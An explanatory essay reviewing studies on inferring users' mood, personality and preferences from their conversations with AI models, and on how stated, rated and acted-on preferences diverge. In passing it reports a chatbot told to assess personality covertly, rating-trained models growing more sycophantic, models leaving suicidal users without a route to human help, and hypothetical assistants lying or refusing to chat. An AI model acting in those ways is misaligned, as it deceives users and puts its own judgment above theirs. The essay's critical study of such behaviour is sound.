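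A longer sample of someone's speech gives a model more evidence, though not necessarily enough. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for up to two minutes about a typical day in the COVID-19 lockdown. The models estimated each person's score on a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose, relationships and other aspects of psychological wellbeing. The highest statistically significant correlation between a model's estimates and people's own scores was 0.44. On a scale from 18 to 126, people rated themselves 92 on average, while the 12 models' average estimates were all lower, ranging from 54 to 86.

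Loweimi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.8 for the best model, but they got it by sorting the recordings by the size of the model's error and leaving out roughly the worst quarter. Removing the largest errors will make any model look more accurate. An assistant can't do the same for Ruth, because it would have to know her true score to tell whether its estimate was far off.

### Comparing ChatGPT conversations with a survey

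Phang and colleagues, at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which is a question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure":

1. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence.
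2. If a broad classifier returns "yes", the model runs the narrower ones linked to it. There are 20 of these, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant used a pet name. If not, they count as "no".
3. Each user's score on a classifier is the share of their conversations that set it off.

Automation protected users' privacy, but it meant nobody could check the results against a human reading of the same conversations. The team had tested each classifier on only a small set of examples.

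They could, however, compare the classifiers' results with users' survey answers. About 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode had answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as the narrower ones for affection and seeking support.

This is some evidence that the classifiers detect emotional use of ChatGPT, but not that they measure wellbeing. The 11 survey questions were about ChatGPT, such as whether the user would be upset to lose access to it, and none asked whether the user was lonely, depressed or satisfied with life. The classifier for relieving loneliness also counts calling the chatbot a friend as a sign, so part of the agreement may come from people saying the same thing in their conversations and in the survey. The comparison was between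 averages for groups of users, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers would be right about one person.

A trial by the same team came closer to testing this because it included questionnaires about the participants themselves. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the trial.

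By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so we can't tell whether heavy use made people lonelier or people who were becoming lonelier used it more.

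The classifiers detected more emotional cues in the conversations of participants who had reported more loneliness at the start, and fewer in those of participants who had reported more contact with others. There was no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, although two of the five broad classifiers were written to detect roughly those things. Perhaps the classifiers missed the signs, or perhaps people who depend on a chatbot don't usually tell it so.

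### Open questions and silent inference

A conversation can also include direct questions about symptoms. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer called Alba on 303 people recruited online, 248 with a mental health condition and 55 healthy controls. Alba, built on GPT-4 Turbo, began with open questions, formed a hypothesis about which condition the person might have, and then asked about each diagnostic criterion for that condition. The system then estimated the probability of each of nine disorders, and the researchers counted 50% or more as a positive result. Participants had filled in a standard rating scale for each disorder in an earlier study.

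The criterion was a diagnosis that participants said a clinician had given them. Many had several.

| Disorder | People reporting it | Alba: sensitivity | Alba: specificity | Scale: sensitivity | Scale: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 193 | 74% | 45% | 66% | 43% |
| Generalised anxiety | 186 | 63% | 39% | 66% | 47% |
| Post-traumatic stress | 98 | 75% | 72% | 69% | 60% |
| ADHD | 57 | 82% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
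| Bipolar disorder | 45 | 79% | 78% | 68% | 64% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 32 | 89% | 88% | 57% | 52% |
| Eating disorders | 32 | 85% | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| Substance use | 31 | 77% | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Autism | 31 | 90% | 90% | 54% | 49% |

Alba did clearly better than the scales for autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder, and about as well for most of the others. The paper's results section reports no significant differences after correction for multiple tests, but its discussion describes Alba as better for these three disorders and depression. The paper also presents its agreement figures as Cohen's kappas, but for seven of the nine disorders they match plain percentage agreement. The published figure for autism is 0.90, but the sensitivity and specificity in the table imply a kappa of about 0.6. That is still far better than the autism scale's kappa, which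 works out at almost exactly 0.

A scale that does no better than chance should raise doubts about the comparison. The depression scale was the PHQ-9, which usually has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, but here they were 66% and 43%. One likely reason is that the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, while a clinician may have made the diagnosis years ago. Someone whose treatment is working can truthfully report a diagnosis of depression and still score low. About half of the participants without a depression diagnosis had other psychiatric conditions, which can also cause poor sleep and low mood.

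Alba had a further advantage because people could tell it their diagnosis, and Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have done so. For those people, Alba's success would show only that it could repeat what they had said. This could matter most for autism, which people often know they have and might well mention in answer to an open question.

Lund University's *AI-assisted interviews increase accuracy in diagnosing mental illness* discloses that Sikström, who led the study, founded the company behind Alba. The announcement says Alba was more accurate for eight of the nine diagnoses, but in the paper's agreement figures it was ahead for six, tied for two and behind for anxiety. A group with no stake in the product should repeat the study with clinicians interviewing the same people.

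Even if the results hold up, they come from interviews that participants knew were about mental health, in which Alba asked them about specific symptoms. An assistant that quietly estimates Ruth's mood from her requests for worksheets has much less evidence.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) examines how much a chatbot's questions affect the accuracy of personality estimates. In the experiment, 566 people each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 estimated five traits from the transcripts. The average correlation between its estimates and the questionnaire was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out information about personality, 0.22 when it was only trying to get to know the person, and 0.12 when it was acting as an ordinary helpful assistant.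 The estimates therefore explained about 20% of the variance in questionnaire scores in the first case and little more than 1% in the last.

An assistant with months of stored conversations would probably do better than GPT-4 did with 15 messages. But the experiment does show that much of the accuracy came from the questions. It also shows that asking isn't always open. The most accurate chatbot had instructions never to reveal that it was assessing anyone, and people found talking to it about as pleasant as talking to the one that was just getting to know them. (Whether users accept being assessed in this way is another matter.)

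### Errors that conversation adds

A questionnaire covers good and bad weeks alike, but in conversation people choose what to bring up. Suppose 20 of Ruth's last 100 days were bad. She mentions how she feels on 12 of the bad days, because she wants help or sympathy, and on 8 of the 80 good ones. Then 60% of the days on which she mentions her feelings are bad, compared with 20% of all her days. An assistant that averaged her remarks would judge her to be much unhappier than she was. Another 100 days of messages wouldn't reduce this bias.

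People plausibly bring assistants more problems than good news, but the evidence is indirect. In the text conversations of the 28-day trial, the most common emotional cues from users were sharing problems, seeking support and relieving loneliness. However, none of the 12 classifiers for user messages covered good news, so the trial couldn't have detected it.

People also write for whoever will read the message. In the data of Li and colleagues, joy, excitement and admiration were more common than anger or disapproval, and they cite earlier research in which social media users mostly shared positive feelings. Ruth might post a photo of a school trip for her friends on the same evening that she complains to her assistant about the paperwork. Both messages can be sincere without representing her day as a whole. She may also tell the assistant she is desperate because she wants the worksheet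 quickly. Participants in the trial disclosed more about themselves when typing than when speaking, possibly because other people could overhear them speak.

The assistant's side of the conversation also affects the evidence. Fang and colleagues assigned topics at random, so people given personal topics should have been no more emotional at the start than people given non-personal ones, but their conversations set off more of the classifiers. A company that compared the two groups would find a difference in "emotional" users that it had created itself. In text conversations, the chatbot and the user also disclosed similar amounts about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that they were mirroring each other. If so, some of what Ruth reveals to a chatty assistant is a response to its chattiness.

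An early warning about this came from research on a widely used set of 189 interviews for detecting depression. The questions are asked by a virtual interviewer called Ellie, who is controlled by a person in another room. Several teams had reported that their models detected depression better when given Ellie's questions along with the answers. Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the models were using the questions as a shortcut.

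In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) extended the test to three collections of interviews. They trained some models only on the participants' words and others only on the interviewer's, then compared their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with missed cases and false alarms. On a collection of 116 Italian interviews, one type of model scored 0.79 from the participants' words and 0.98 from the interviewer's. The difference was smaller on the original collection, where the better type of model scored 0.85 from the participants' words and 0.88 from the interviewer's.

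A model can identify depressed people from the interviewer's questions alone because those questions depend on earlier answers. "Do you feel therapy is useful?" makes sense only after someone has mentioned therapy. A model that relies on this question is using what the interviewer has already learned, and it would fail with an interviewer who asked everyone the same things. This shortcut worked less consistently on interviews the researchers had kept aside for a final test, where one type of model did much better on the original collection with the participants' words than with the interviewer's questions (0.68 against 0.53).

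A general assistant's own replies could mislead it in a similar way. Suppose it takes Ruth's remark about fractions as a sign of distress and answers, "That sounds really hard." If a model later summarises the chat for the assistant's memory, it may well record that she was struggling, because her ambiguous remark is followed by a sympathetic reply that treats her as unhappy. The next time she is curt, that note will seem to confirm the assistant's guess, even though it came from the guess. Basing the estimate only on Ruth's messages would partly fix this, but the assistant's replies will still have influenced what she wrote.

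Alba's design has a related weakness. After its opening questions, it checked the criteria for the condition those questions suggested, so it could easily miss a second one. Depression and anxiety correlated at 0.79 in the rating scales, 0.44 in the diagnoses people reported, and 0.23 in Alba's assessments. Sikström and colleagues present Alba's figure as a sign that it separates the two conditions better, but it is also well below the figure for reported diagnoses. Alba may have understated how often the two occur together because it stopped looking once it had found one.

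### Noticing distress and acting on it

An assistant can also read a conversation correctly but respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. For each conversation, clinicians also agreed on what a good reply should do, such as recognising the crisis, calming the person down and pointing them to suitable help. Three other language models judged whether each reply did these things.

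The typical model met 83% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, 70% of those for directing people to help, and only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of cases where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted. This rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

Most of the incomplete responses still offered some help, but it was too general or left out a step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the final reply gave no route to human help, and in 5.5% the whole conversation gave none. If the complete responses all gave one, then about 6% of recognised crises ended in a reply with no route to human help and about 2% had none at any point, which are still serious failures when someone is suicidal.

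The scores depend on some debatable choices, such as whether a reply has to name the user's distress to count as recognizing it or can show in other ways that the model has understood. Clinicians differed on this, which is partly why they agreed least about recognition. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and the conversations were simulations in which the user followed a fixed script.

When the researchers told the models a criterion, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but they didn't prefer that reply when they compared the two without being told. For 39% of the missed steps towards help that the researchers examined in this way, the model argued that leaving the step out had been right. Better detection of distress wouldn't change these responses, because the models and the clinicians disagree about what a person in that state needs. Rein and colleagues leave open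 which is right.

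## Stated, rated and acted-on preferences

A good reply to most requests depends largely on what the user wants, although some replies to a suicidal person are better than others whatever that person would like to hear. Users can give conflicting evidence about what they want. Suppose Ruth wrote in her custom instructions months ago that she wants short answers, but the assistant has sometimes given her long ones since then, and she has rated those higher.

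Ruth's instruction is a stated preference. Her ratings point to a revealed preference, which is what a person's ratings, choices or behaviour imply they want. Economists mostly use "revealed preference" for choices, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of what AI models themselves prefer, uses it for a disposition to choose one thing over another. Ratings are a borderline case because they are also self-reports. Ruth can skew a rating or tap one carelessly, as she can with her Friday check-in, but a rating is about one answer in front of her, whereas her instruction is about answers in general.

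The conflict may not even be real. Suppose the assistant has mostly given her short answers to spelling checks and long answers to requests for lesson plans, and she has rated 20 of them out of 100:

| Request | Average rating, short answers | Average rating, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling check | 70 (9 answers) | 65 (1 answer) |
| Lesson plan | 90 (1 answer) | 85 (9 answers) |
| Both together | 72 | 83 |

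For either kind of request, Ruth rates short answers five points higher than long ones. But long answers average 11 points more overall because most of them are lesson plans, which she finds more useful. To avoid wrongly concluding that she prefers long answers, one has to compare answers to the same request.

### How the two can differ without anyone lying

People may not know what influences them. As Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

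More recent evidence suggests that people know their own preferences better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then asked how much each attribute had mattered. The answers correlated with the weights implied by people's choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and at 0.57 in one on films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research. So people often have fair insight when somebody lists the attributes for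 them. Ruth's assistant doesn't list the attributes of its answers, and she may never have thought of length as something she was judging.

A second reason is that a general question and a particular answer bring different things to mind. Ruth, for example, was probably thinking of spelling checks when she wrote her instruction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses written wishes of this kind and treats them as "top of mind" preferences, shaped by what people have recently come across and can remember.

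Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how much information is lost when people describe their preferences. They had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the instructions and another received the 13 choices, and both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Claude predicted 71% of the new choices correctly from the instructions, 74% from the past choices, and 65% with no information about the person. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions' accuracy, provided they came from the less obvious questions. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's choices, these did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing so. People were also poor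 at judging which method suited them. Among those for whom the method made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically no better than guessing.

The comparison somewhat favours past choices, because the agents were predicting more choices of the same kind. It would be less convincing for someone who regrets their choices.

Some preferences may be hard to put into words even when people try. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that judged texts by written criteria with models trained directly on 317 million human judgments. It estimated that written criteria capture at least 85% of shared preferences in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These are group preferences, and written criteria captured less where more people took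 part in the judgment, so they could capture more of one person's preferences.

The third possibility is that Ruth had no settled preference until somebody asked. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

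The experiment suggests that many choices between AI responses are weak, and that people will sincerely explain a preference they never expressed. It doesn't show that people have no preferences about AI responses. The participants had no stake in the texts and couldn't see the two side by side, and 40% of them showed some sign of awareness, so a few may have noticed and kept quiet.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

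The best data for comparing stated and rated preferences come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI, and most of them then had about six conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these opening responses, rated by 1,396 people. The survey had asked how important it was that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and well written, reflect the person's values, and present several viewpoints. The researchers devised a text feature to stand in for each of these seven attributes, such as the number of caution phrases for safety. They added five features that the survey had left out, including length. Then they estimated how each feature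 went with ratings among answers to the same message, with the other features, the model and the position on the screen held constant:

| Feature | In the survey? | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
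| Caution phrases | Yes | +0.05 |

Answer length had the strongest association with ratings, although nobody had asked people whether they cared about it. The effect was larger when the person's message was long or the topic was controversial. It was only 1.84 points in later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model.

This doesn't mean that people want very long answers. PRISM's designers had told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median response had 57, so a "long" answer was often a fuller paragraph. Someone who rated such an answer above a two-line reply could still sincerely ask ChatGPT for shorter answers today. The features together raised the share of variance explained within conversations only from 19.5% to 25.6%. The rest depends on things such as whether the answer was right, or on chance.

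### Why priorities matched perceptions but not text features

If people know what they want, those who care most about factual answers should reward factual answers most. In equation form:

weight a person gives an attribute = average weight + match × stated importance

A match of zero would mean that people's stated priorities are unrelated to their ratings. Chen and colleagues measured importance relative to each person's own average because nearly everyone said nearly everything was important, with helpfulness averaging 90 out of 100 and factuality 89.

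With the text features, the match averaged 0.08 rating points across the seven attributes, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then replaced each text feature with the reputation of the model that wrote the response. A model's reputation for factuality, for example, was how factual other participants had found its chosen answers. With reputations, the match averaged 0.93. People who cared relatively more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it.

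The most likely explanation is that most of the text features were poor measures. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of invented dates would score well. It had almost no relationship with how factual people found an answer, and caution phrases had almost no relationship with how safe people found it. But people did find longer answers more factual. A person who says "I want facts" may therefore reward length without knowing it, because length helps make an answer look informative.

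One explanation for part of the gap is that a reputation averages many people's opinions, which makes it more reliable than a word count. The seven reputations were also very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.92, so they partly measure general quality. But general quality can't be the full explanation, because the match fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute. They added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it should be tested again.

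Poor measurement can therefore account for part of a gap between what people say and what they reward. A researcher who had stopped at the text features would have concluded that people don't know what they want, when much of the gap came from how it was measured.

### Asking for shorter answers

Ruth's instruction is more concrete than "factual" or "creative". The closest equivalent in PRISM is the comments people wrote after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these for requests about length and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

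These requests did track ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers after every conversation would give length roughly no weight, but hardly anyone comes close to asking that often. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about length.

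There is less evidence about people like Ruth, who want brevity, than about people who want more detail, because far fewer people asked for brevity. The search rules also caught only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found. Requests showed no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation, where one would expect the closest match. Still, the results suggest that an assistant should treat "shorter, please" as stronger evidence about length than anything it could deduce from a list of values.

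People also rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings correlated strongly with how well they thought the response did on that attribute, and hardly at all with the response's measured features. If Ruth says "I chose it because it was helpful", she may be describing her impression accurately without revealing that bullet points helped create it. But people gave both ratings in the same questionnaire after the conversation, so some of the correlation may come from people keeping their answers consistent.

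### How much it helps to know the person

People in PRISM differed in how much they preferred longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of about 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 prefers the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

Finding out whether Ruth is that person is much harder. In simulations matched to the data, weights for length estimated from one half of a person's conversations (about three) correlated at only 0.044 with those from the other half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take roughly 65 conversations, each with up to four rated answers.

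So it is no surprise that personal information barely improved predictions. A model that ignored who was rating put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Chen and colleagues then added different kinds of information about the person:

| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Requests and comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's own past taste for particular models | +0.13 |
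| Stated priorities, matched with reputations | +0.02 |
| Stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better model of everyone's ratings | +1.11 |

Using the best personal information would get about one more pair right in every 1,000, while using the better general model would get about 11 more right. This result comes from six short conversations per person with models from 2023, and an assistant with a year of Ruth's chats has far more information about her. But a company that claims its personalisation works should compare it with a strong general model, because an improvement over a weak one may not come from information about the individual.

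Small samples may explain why one study found much larger differences between people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous responses. These personal rankings correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 by one standard method and 0.04 by another. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. However, the typical user had sent only a few dozen queries, which leaves a handful of votes per model. Since the two methods gave such different results from the same votes, they are probably picking up a lot of noise.

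### PRISM-X and what people did

About two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ran a new experiment with 530 of its participants, from 52 countries. In each of four rounds, participants talked to four models at once without knowing which was which. Each round had a different topic, one of which was emotional wellbeing. All the models used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, except for some of the prompted versions.

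| Model | Favourite after its first reply | Later rating, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings, with a component for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on everybody's ratings, and the personal component added about 1.5 points out of 100. Using the written description, which is how deployed assistants usually personalise, made the replies worse. This may not happen with stronger models, and much of the decline seems to be because these replies were shorter.

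Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic (by 0.50 points) and more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.63 points), as scored from 1 to 10 by another AI model. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even after adjustment for length. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points, though the association with being specific was about twice as large. Hardly anybody asks for flattery in a settings field, so this preference shows up in ratings but not in instructions. The ratings don't show whether these traits are good for people.

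Participants also ranked the models and gave the most they would hypothetically pay for each. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, provided another measure of preference. The model they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72.3% of the time. Explicit measures and behaviour matched only about 30 to 39% of the time. With four models, two unrelated measures would match about 25% of the time. Corrected for chance on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, agreement is about 0.63 between ratings and willingness to pay, and 0.07 to 0.19 between explicit measures and behaviour.

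The behaviour in this experiment is too ambiguous to show that people's actions reveal what they really want and their ratings don't. Participants were told to talk to every model, and someone may write more to a model because it is interesting or because it keeps misunderstanding them. The 72.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people gave both answers in one sitting and no money changed hands. The figures do show that a company can't substitute one measure for the other. If it used the length of Ruth's chats instead of her ratings, it would often choose a different model for her.

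### Agreeing with one's own old words

At the end of the experiment, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Of the 530 participants, 488 (92%) said it did. The researchers then invited all 530 to edit the text to reflect their current preferences, and 248 (46.8%) changed something.

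These groups must overlap. Only 42 people had not agreed, so even if all of them edited, at least 206 people changed a statement they had just endorsed. Kirk and colleagues regard the edits as small because editors changed 121 characters on average, but that is about 20 words in a statement of two to five sentences. Character count is also a poor guide to meaning, since fixing a paragraph's spelling might take 30 changes, while adding "never" takes five letters. The edits ranged from wording corrections to new exceptions and deleted rules.

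Showing people their earlier words probably raises agreement because it saves them from having to think again, it encourages them to be consistent, and some people agree by default. Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made, so people should find their own statements even easier to accept. Many of the statements were also hard to disagree with because they asked for an AI that was honest, unbiased or polite. Some participants might have endorsed a stranger's statement just as readily.

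The same problem affects the comparison of topics between the two years. The only topic that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. But the 2025 texts were the 2023 texts with any changes participants had made, so a wish that had faded would still count unless the participant had removed it.

The 92% is therefore evidence that few people reject what they wrote two years earlier, but not that they would write it again. To test that, researchers could give half of the participants a blank box to fill in before showing them anything. They could also occasionally include someone else's statement to see how many people accept it as their own. For the same reason, Ruth's assistant would learn more by asking her again how long its answers should be than by reading her old instruction back to her.

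### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and putting it through the same experiment.

The model a person ranked first was also the one they had rated highest in 68.8% of trials, which gives a fair standard for judging GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own conversations in their role. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o was also strongly biased towards whichever model came first in its instructions, ranking it best in 44.9% of trials, compared with 7.2% for the one that came last.

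The simulated users were much more accurate in aggregate. Their overall preferences among the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with those of the real participants, although a high correlation is easier to get with only four models. So simulation may be able to show which of two models is more popular and still be nearly useless for predicting what Ruth would like. GPT-4o is an old model and the role-play was basic, so newer simulators may be more accurate.

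This limits what one can learn from benchmarks that test whether an assistant can discover a user's hidden preferences. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play users with up to three fixed preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and tested whether assistants could uncover them by asking questions. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. This is a reasonable test of whether an assistant asks useful questions, but it leaves out most of the difficulties in this section because the simulated user has clear preferences that never change and always answers truthfully.

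### Being asked and being watched

Kirk and colleagues also had participants rate six ways of personalising an AI for usefulness, comfort and control, and averaged these ratings into an acceptability score. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things without asking.

The second figure averages very different practices. Acceptability was about 64 for learning from the full chat history, 61 for demographics, 50 for psychological characteristics such as mood or mental health, and 36 for watching facial expressions or eye movements through a camera. Without the camera, the average for inference would be about 58. People therefore object less to an assistant that learns from old chats than the headline gap suggests, but inferring mood, as Ruth's assistant does when it interprets a curt message, is among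 the less welcome methods.

These ratings are also stated preferences, with the same weaknesses. Someone who gives chat history a low acceptability rating may leave ChatGPT's memory on for years because it is convenient. The ratings still matter when they don't predict behavior, because people may put up with things they find unacceptable, and leaving a default setting alone is weak evidence of consent.

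### What each signal can support

| Signal | What it can support | What it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| General priorities, such as "factual" | Which qualities matter more to this person than others | How long or how formatted an answer should be |
| A concrete request, such as "shorter" | A default for that feature in similar tasks | A rule for every task, indefinitely |
| A rating or choice among answers to one request | Which of those answers the person liked more | Why they liked it |
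| Ratings pooled over many users | What a typical user rewards | What an unusual user wants |
| Behaviour, such as writing more | What held the person's attention | That they liked it |
| Agreement with an old statement | That the person doesn't reject it | That they would say it unprompted |

Assistants differ in how they resolve conflicts between these signals. Ellis and Huang gave models a person's instructions and past choices. When the two favored different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ruth might therefore get short answers from one assistant and long ones from the other, given the same evidence.

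The assistant should probably follow her instruction for spelling checks, where it fits the task and nothing contradicts it. A few high ratings for long lesson plans are too little evidence to overturn it, especially if she never saw a short version of the same plan. The assistant could show her both versions and let her choose, or give the short plan and offer the details underneath.

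## Approval in the moment, considered approval and benefit

Suppose Ruth compares the two lesson plans, picks the long one and gives it a thumbs-up. This is decent evidence that she liked it when she read it. A company might also take it to show that the plan has her considered approval, meaning approval she would still give later, informed and after reflection, and that the plan did her some good. Any of the three can be true without the others:

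| Liked it at the time | Would approve on reflection | Better off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The assistant calls her angry email to the head teacher brave. She sends it and regrets it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | It helps her rearrange her evenings to care for her mother. She is exhausted, but would do it again. |
| Yes | No | Yes | It invents a compliment from a colleague. She gets on better at work, but would be furious to learn that it lied. |
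| No | Yes | Yes | It tells her that a lesson plan she is proud of is far too crowded. She cuts it, and the lesson goes well. |
| No | Yes | No | She asks about her mother's prognosis and gets an honest answer. She sleeps badly for weeks, but is glad she knows. |
| No | No | Yes | It refuses to chat after midnight. She sleeps better, and still thinks her bedtime is none of its business. |

A thumbs-up rules out at most the last three rows. It doesn't distinguish the first three from each other, or from the ordinary case in which she likes an answer, still approves of it later and benefits from it.

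### Why engagement can't settle it

Companies also infer approval from how much people use a product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. They compare the problem to a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

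The model describes a person looking through a feed of posts or videos. The person has a reflective side, with goals for the visit, and an impulsive side, which reaches for the next item.

1. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
2. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability *q*. On average it therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.
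3. After each item, there is also a probability *p* that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one, without the person considering whether to leave.
4. Once the reflective side has had enough, the person can leave only when the impulsive side lets go. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and is worth nothing.

Adding up the two parts of the visit gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

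net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Let *v* be 3 and *W* be 1, and compare four feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| As compulsive as the person will tolerate | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the visit from five items to nine, but one makes the person worse off and the other makes them much better off. A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, visits grow to 15 items, at which point the person gets no benefit from them. Beyond that, the person stops opening the app, so the company sees visits lengthen steadily and then suddenly stop.

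Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. Suppose an assistant can answer a question in two messages worth 3 each or five worth 1.5 each. After subtracting 1 per message for the user's time, the short version has a net value of 4 and the long one 2.5, yet the long one looks more engaging.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if nothing on offer is very compulsive and everything is worth about the same. They also suggest asking people how much they had wanted to view. In the two nine-item feeds, the answers would average five and nine items respectively, so the company could tell which feed it is running.

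The model assumes that the reflective side's wishes are the person's real ones, so its "value" is closer to considered approval than to benefit. That assumption is open to dispute, since someone who calls an evening of silly videos a waste may just be too hard on themselves. The model also describes feeds, whereas an assistant normally waits for the user to type something. The nearest equivalent is probably an assistant that ends every answer with a tempting offer to do more. A thumbs-up isn't an impulse in the same sense, since people stop to give it, but they usually do so before they have found out whether the advice works.

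### The feedback behind the GPT-4o update

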